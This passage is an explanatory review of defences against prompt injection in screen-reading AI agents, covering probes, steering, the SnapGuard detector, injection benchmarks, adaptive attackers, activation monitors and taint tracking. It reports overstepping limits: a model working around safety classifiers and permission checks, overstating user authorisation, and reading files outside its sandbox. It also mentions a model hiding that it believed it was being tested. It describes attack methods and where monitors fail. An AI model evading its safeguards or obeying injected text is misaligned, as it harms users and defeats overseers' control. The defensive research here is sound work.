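It is less clear that the probe detects the acting model's intentions. Dong and colleagues fed transcripts from other models through Qwen3-8B and applied its probe, which detected injections about as well as those models' own probes did. This is useful for monitoring closed models, but it suggests that the signal reflects the transcript's content, because Qwen3-8B wasn't choosing any of the actions.

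Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, separated noticing from following by comparing five internal signals on 2,000 typed attacks per model. For each signal they calculated one AUC for attacks that worked and another for attacks that failed, both against the same 1,000 harmless inputs:

| Signal | Qwen3.6-35B: failed / successful | Gemma-4-26B: failed / successful |
|---|---|---|
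| Probe trained to detect injections (PIShield) | 0.898 / 0.637 | 0.980 / 0.821 |
| Attack-related concepts in the activations (J-lens) | 0.850 / 0.753 | 0.788 / 0.519 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.812 / 0.873 | 0.615 / 0.855 |
| Resemblance to a system message (role probe) | 0.631 / 0.822 | 0.757 / 0.802 |
| Attention drawn away from the user's instruction (Attention Tracker) | 0.691 / 0.949 | 0.636 / 0.887 |

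The PIShield and J-lens signals were stronger for attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can more easily reject an injection that it clearly represents as suspicious. The attention signal was stronger for attacks that succeeded, which makes sense because a model must use the injected text to follow its instruction. A developer who judged PIShield by its overall score would miss that it is weakest on successful attacks, which are the ones that do harm.

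Part of the difference may come from wording. To get more successes, the researchers rewrote some failed attacks to make the injected instruction sound more authoritative, and these rewrites make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks. But Qwen shows the same pattern, and rewrites make up only 53 of its 800 successful attacks.

### Who the model takes to be speaking

The role probe in that comparison comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, which uses such probes to measure "Userness", or how strongly a model represents a piece of text as coming from the user.

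Inside four text models, a message that sounds like a user looks much like a user's message even when its label is wrong, so the writing matters more than the markers. When the researchers marked real user messages as tool output, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the corresponding score for tool output never rose above 20%.

Userness also predicted whether an agent would obey a command. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the researchers kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command's Userness was in the lowest group and 70% when it was in the highest.

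This could explain why the agent would follow the banner. If the banner's words produced high Userness, the agent would mistake them for the user's. But the experiments used only typed text. A screenshot's image tokens differ from all typed tokens, whoever wrote the words, and that difference might keep Userness low or make the probes useless.

Userness may also predict obedience without causing it. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested this on two text models and found different results. On gpt-oss-20b, successful attacks had higher Userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers measured, and steering along the direction for the user's role changed how often attacks worked. On Qwen3-30B, Userness didn't predict success, and steering along that direction had no effect.

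### Steering the untrusted text

CounterSteer, which Russinovich tested on text-only agents, uses a direction tied to whether the model follows injected text. To find it for each model, Russinovich took the average activations on injected text that the model had followed and subtracted the average on similar text that it had resisted. Russinovich accepted a direction only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer injections and adding it made the model follow more. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the accepted direction raised the attack success rate from 13.5% to 55.8%. Russinovich rejected another candidate that separated attacks cleanly but changed the success rate by less than half a percentage point.

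ARGUS steers the answer, while CounterSteer steers the untrusted text before the answer begins. It changes the activation h of every token in a tool result:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the direction, σ is the typical spread of activations along it, and α sets the strength. Dividing by the new length and multiplying by the old one restores the original length. If h = (4, 3) and ασd = (4, 0), the subtraction leaves (0, 3), and rescaling to the original length of 5 gives (0, 5). CounterSteer applies this to all tool results, so it has no detector for an attacker to evade.

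Results on AgentDojo were good for all five models:

| Model | Attacks succeed, undefended | Attacks succeed, CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

On gpt-oss-20b, all the remaining successful attacks came from tasks where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. An automated attacker that rewrote its injections up to six times against the defended agent succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% without the defence. Few activation-based defences have been tested this way. Russinovich also built a version of AGRI for the same model. It let through slightly fewer attacks (14.3%), but the agent completed only 78.0% as many ordinary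 tasks as it did undefended. An attempt to adapt ARGUS's strength rule to text agents gave no valid measurement, so the two steering methods have not been compared directly.

A screenshot also arrives as a tool result, so a developer could try subtracting a similar direction from all its image tokens. That would include tokens outside the patches where a command is printed, to which copies of the command spread in Liu and colleagues' experiments. But a direction learned from typed text might not fit image tokens, and the edit would also affect the tokens for prices and buttons. Even with text, gpt-oss-20b lost 10.8 points on multiple-choice questions when the questions were inside the steered text.

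CounterSteer is much weaker when the attacker changes only a detail of the agent's action, such as the account that receives a payment. A search over different wordings found a successful attack for 13 of 18 test cases, compared with all 18 on the undefended model. Probes on the injected text could barely predict whether the model would adopt the false detail (AUC 0.527), but probes at the point where the model wrote that detail into its command could (0.824 to 0.903). Between those two points, the model had typically quoted the attacker's sentence in its reasoning and then accepted it. When Russinovich also steered every generated token, 4 of 65 attacks succeeded, compared with 5 without that steering. ARGUS also steers generated tokens, but its tests include no attack that changes a detail of something the user asked for.

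## Defending an agent that has to read its screen

Steering can make a model follow fewer injected instructions, but only someone who has the model's weights can read or change its activations. A company that builds a shopping agent on Claude or GPT-6 usually uses the model through an API, so it can control which screenshots the model receives and which clicks the agent carries out, but it can't steer the model.

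A developer with access to the model's weights still can't protect the agent by stopping it from reading. To buy the cheapest glasses, the agent has to read the prices, the delivery terms and the words on the "Buy Now" button, and the banner's words reach it in the same way. Methods that remove text directions or switch off text heads, such as Dyslexify, are unsuitable for a shopping agent because they make the model worse at reading.

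### Reading, obeying and acting

A defence can change what the agent reads, whether it obeys what it reads, or what its actions can do:

| What changes | Examples | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Switching off text heads, painting over text, blocking a suspicious page | The agent loses information it needs | The weights for text heads, only the screenshot for the others |
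| Obeying | Training on injections, steering | The model may become worse at its ordinary work | The weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model |
| Acting | Asking the user, a classifier on clicks, fixed limits | Delays, and some legitimate actions blocked | The program that carries out the actions |

Painting over only the banner would leave the rest of the screen readable, but the developer would need a detector to identify which words are the attack. The detector will sometimes be wrong, because a phrase like "open this link" could also be the label on a legitimate button.

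Defenses that change which instructions an agent obeys still let it read its screen. Training the agent to ignore injected instructions adds no delay when it runs, but Lu and colleagues point out that it can miss attacks unlike those in the training data and can weaken instruction-following in general. In their own tests, it also made the model less accurate on clean pictures. They consider warnings in the prompt fragile because an attacker who gets the application to reveal its prompt can tailor an injection to it.

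Controls on an agent's actions work however the instruction reached the model, so they also apply to pixel patterns that contain no words. They miss attacks that produce an ordinary action. For example, if a user asks the agent to buy glasses and a seller's doctored picture changes which pair it buys, a rule about purchases won't catch the attack, because the user did ask for a purchase.

### What SnapGuard looks for

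SnapGuard, a detector from Du and colleagues, is meant for developers without access to the agent's weights. Its only input is the screenshot, without the agent's activations, the page's code or even the user's request. It is therefore image processing rather than interpretability, although the paper describes it as an analysis of "representations".

It checks how much the sharpness of the picture varies. At each pixel, it calculates the gradient g, which is large at the edge of a letter and close to zero on a blank background. It then takes the variance of the gradient's size over the whole screenshot:

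φ = mean(‖g‖²) − (mean ‖g‖)²

Du and colleagues observed that injected content tends to make φ unusually low. They set the threshold at 4,450 to try to keep this test from flagging more than 5% of clean images. In their illustrations, two clean images scored about 17,000 and two attacked ones scored 457 and 2,672.

SnapGuard also looks for suspicious text. It inverts the nearly white areas in a copy of the screenshot to bring out faint lettering, then runs an ordinary OCR program on both the copy and the original. It searches the combined text for four kinds of wording: prompts to interact, requests for passwords or other credentials, invitations to follow a link, and orders to override earlier instructions. The search uses fixed patterns, so a developer can see which one caused an alert.

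The test set had 2,185 attacked images from eight kinds of attack and 948 clean ones. The table compares SnapGuard with GPT-4o, which the researchers prompted to look for injections:

| Test images | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups | 70% caught | 84% caught |
| Posts on ordinary sites (WASP) | 71% | 92% |
| VPI-Bench, browser agents | 82% | 89% |
| VPI-Bench, computer-use agents | 81% | 93% |
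| Hidden page elements (EIA) | 80% | 80% |
| Pixel changes to a page (WebInject) | 53% | 0% |
| Altered product picture by itself | 75% | 4% |
| Altered product picture in a screenshot | 13% | 0% |
| Average over the attacks | 66% | 55% |
| Clean single images | 4% false alarms | 0% false alarms |
| Clean screenshots | 14% false alarms | 0% false alarms |
| Time per image | 1.81 seconds | 14.50 seconds |

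SnapGuard has the better average, but only because of the attacks that alter pixels. On the first four rows, which are closest to the banner, GPT-4o caught more attacks and raised no false alarms. SnapGuard's advantage there is speed. Du and colleagues cite research finding that delays of more than four seconds noticeably worsen the experience of using an agent, which would rule out GPT-4o's check, since it takes 14.5 seconds at every step. SnapGuard also needs no graphics processor, and OCR takes up almost 99% of its running time.

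A detector that measures the whole page at once can miss altered product pictures. SnapGuard caught 75% of these pictures when it checked them alone, but flagged only 13% of the screenshots that contained them. It also flagged 14% of clean screenshots, so an alert on a screenshot gives the developer no evidence of this attack.

A calculation shows why a small region might escape detection. Suppose a fifth of a page's pixels have a gradient of 200 and the rest have zero. The mean square is 8,000 and the mean is 40, so φ = 8,000 − 1,600 = 6,400. A completely flat banner over 4% of the page, covering edges and background in proportion, lowers φ only to about 6,200, still well above the threshold. Any alert would therefore have to come from the banner's text.

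Both parts of SnapGuard contribute to detection. Without the sharpness test, it caught 49% of attacks with 5% false alarms. When the researchers replaced the text patterns with a small language model as classifier, it caught 37% with 18% false alarms. Heavy visual noise did not hurt the results, and moderate noise slightly improved them. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that SnapGuard mostly picks up global texture. If so, it may partly be detecting other differences between the attacked and clean images, much as Li and colleagues' probe reacted to any banner with characters on it. Testing SnapGuard on clean pages with harmless banners in the same style would be a good control. The researchers leave attackers who adapt to SnapGuard for future work.

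### When one alert in a hundred is real

About 70% of the images in SnapGuard's test set contain attacks. The share on the web must be far lower, so a larger fraction of alerts there would be false alarms, even if the detector's error rates were the same as in the test.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 screenshots carries an injection, and a detector catches 99% of injections with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million screenshots, 100 contain an injection and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the 999,900 clean screenshots, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

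99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

or about 1 in 100. In general, if c is the share of injections caught, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of screenshots with an injection, the chance that an alert is real is

cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π))

Catching the last 1% of injections would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real. To make half the alerts real, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. With SnapGuard's average catch rate of 66% and its 14% false alarm rate on screenshots, only about 1 alert in 2,100 would be real.

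The user would quickly notice a high false-alarm rate. If false alarms are independent, a task with ten screenshots has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm when the rate is 1% per screenshot, and a 78% chance when it is 14%. In practice, screenshots of the same page would tend to set off the detector together, so some tasks would run without interruption while others would stop repeatedly.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alert. If the agent stops and asks the user, a detector whose alerts are right 1% of the time is worth having only when a successful attack would do more than about 100 times as much harm as an interruption (assuming that stopping prevents the attack). That may be true before a bank transfer, but not before scrolling down a page. Many more false alarms are acceptable when the response is less disruptive. AGRI, for instance, only adds a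 short reminder to the model's reasoning when its probe fires, and the agent carries on.

### Success rates for recent Claude models

Training seems to have made the largest difference so far. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attack attempts on computer-use agents with extended thinking succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 12.0% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.43% against Mythos Preview. In browser tests without extra safeguards, 1 of 148 attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded. Anthropic reports that in its agent safety tests, the later Claude Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resistance to injection.

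The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for browser agents across 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, since at that rate all 129 attacks would still fail about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). According to the same article, OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

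The fullest account is in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026. (Version 5.2 followed in November, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) It includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which collected attacks from public competitions and kept 1,804 that worked well across several models. They cover coding, software tools and computer use in 37 scenarios, and try to cause irreversible harm such as leaking data or moving money. Gray Swan estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in a given number of attempts:

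| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The conditions weren't identical, since the Claude models ran without their special protection against injection but with Anthropic's general blocking classifiers, and the other models may have had additional safeguards.

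Fable 5.1 was much more vulnerable to attacks when operating a screen than when coding or using software tools, a difference its average does not show. After 15 attempts, attacks had succeeded in 4.1% of cases with computer use, 0.3% with coding and 0.0% with software tools.

Scores like these also go out of date. The Decoder reported attack success rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. The September results add nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and both rates more than doubled. Anthropic had also changed the test conditions to let its classifiers pass some requests to an older model, but that probably didn't cause the increase, because Fable 5 did no worse on the requests that went to the older model.

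### Attackers who keep trying

A fixed list of attacks can't show how a defence holds up against an attacker who studies it. Anthropic warns that such lists can give a false sense of security. It cites *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences against both jailbreaks and injections. Attacks on CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b succeeded more than twice as often when the attacker could reword its injections, although Lu and colleagues expect steering to be hard to bypass without access to the model's weights.

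For coding agents, Anthropic publishes results against a trained attacker called Shade, also from Gray Swan. Shade practised on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then had 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Anthropic ran the test with and without its "prompt injection probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. All of these results are with thinking enabled:

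| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | With probes | Scenarios broken at least once, no probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

On Fable 5.1, the probes stopped nearly four-fifths of the successful attempts, but the attacker still got through at least once in 18 scenarios. The scenario count matters more for an attacker who can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes, because that attacker needs only a few successes.

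The two tests also rank the models differently. In the fixed benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Opus 5, yet Shade succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5. The results aren't directly comparable because the fixed benchmark covers more than coding. Still, a buyer who relied on that benchmark alone would choose the model that did worse against Shade.

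It's unclear whether Shade overstates or understates the danger. A real attacker rarely knows the exact task or gets 200 attempts without being noticed. But Shade didn't train against the newest models, and an attacker who did might succeed more often. Anthropic's browser tests have the same limit, because the researchers took attacks from testing on Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. Some still work on those models when the extra safeguards are off.

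### Monitors that look inside the model

Anthropic's injection probes may read activations, as the probes in ARGUS and AGRI do, but Anthropic's description would fit a separate text classifier equally well. The fall from 9.26% to 2.05% is therefore evidence for checking inputs, not for activation-based monitoring.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team wants them because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes reading their output less useful. The tools are mainly meant to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention, which is a broader problem than injection.

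One tool of this kind is the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the pair together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The second copy can't restore important information that the description leaves out, so training pushes the first copy to write informative descriptions.

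Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. A description produced the same way just before the shopping agent clicks might reveal that it is following the banner. However, the training rewards descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, so they may not be true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training anyway, and checked their case studies with other methods. Researchers have time for such checks in an audit, but a monitor on a live agent has to decide before the next click.

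In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) objects more generally that a model computes with activations, and that translating them into words always loses something. A monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning, or on activation features that people have defined in words, can therefore miss what the model is doing. Mickens concludes that no such monitor can be completely sound, and that developers also need protection that doesn't depend on understanding the model.

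The argument about guarantees is convincing, but it is little help in estimating how often a monitor fails. A bank would still want a monitor that stopped 95% of attacks, as long as the bank didn't rely on it to protect every account.

### Limiting what a page can trigger

The simplest protection that doesn't depend on understanding the model is to ask the user before any risky action. This works best when the program that carries out the action writes the question, using the actual price and recipient. If a fooled agent writes it, the agent may describe the purchase as the one the user wanted. Frequent questions also weaken the protection, since people who have approved fifty harmless clicks are unlikely to read the next request closely.

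Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces some of these questions with a classifier. Its default "auto mode" combines the injection probes with a check that blocks potentially dangerous actions, including when the agent controls a browser. Anthropic notes that an attack has to get past both. If each misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, only 1% get through. If both miss the same attacks, 10% get through. Attacks that imitate ordinary business are a likely example of this, because a fake notice about an expired session resembles normal screen content and clicking its button resembles a normal action.

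The agent must also be unable to change or bypass these checks. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 and found that in rare cases, fewer than 0.01% of the completions it examined, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model was trying to finish the user's task and no attacker was involved, but an attacker who injects an instruction could benefit from the same behaviour.

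Mickens recommends taint tracking, an older technique from computer security. A program labels data from an untrusted source as tainted and passes the label on to everything computed from it. Before changing a protected part of the system, the program checks the data involved for the label and blocks the change if it finds one. Mickens would treat everything the model produces as tainted and have the developer decide in advance which parts of the system it must never influence. The rule applies whether the model misread the page, followed instructions in a banner or reacted to a pattern of pixels.

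For the shopping agent, the delivery address and spending limit could come from a form that the user fills in and the model cannot change. The protection then depends on the software that enforces it, which is why Mickens also calls for robust isolation of the agent and outside audits of the set-up. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

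Taint tracking can't protect everything the agent does, because the agent's job is to let a web page influence a purchase. Once the screenshot is in the model's context, every output may depend on the price, the banner or both, and the taint label doesn't show which. If the address and the spending limit are locked, the banner can't make the agent send the glasses to a stranger or empty the account, but it can still make the agent buy the wrong pair.
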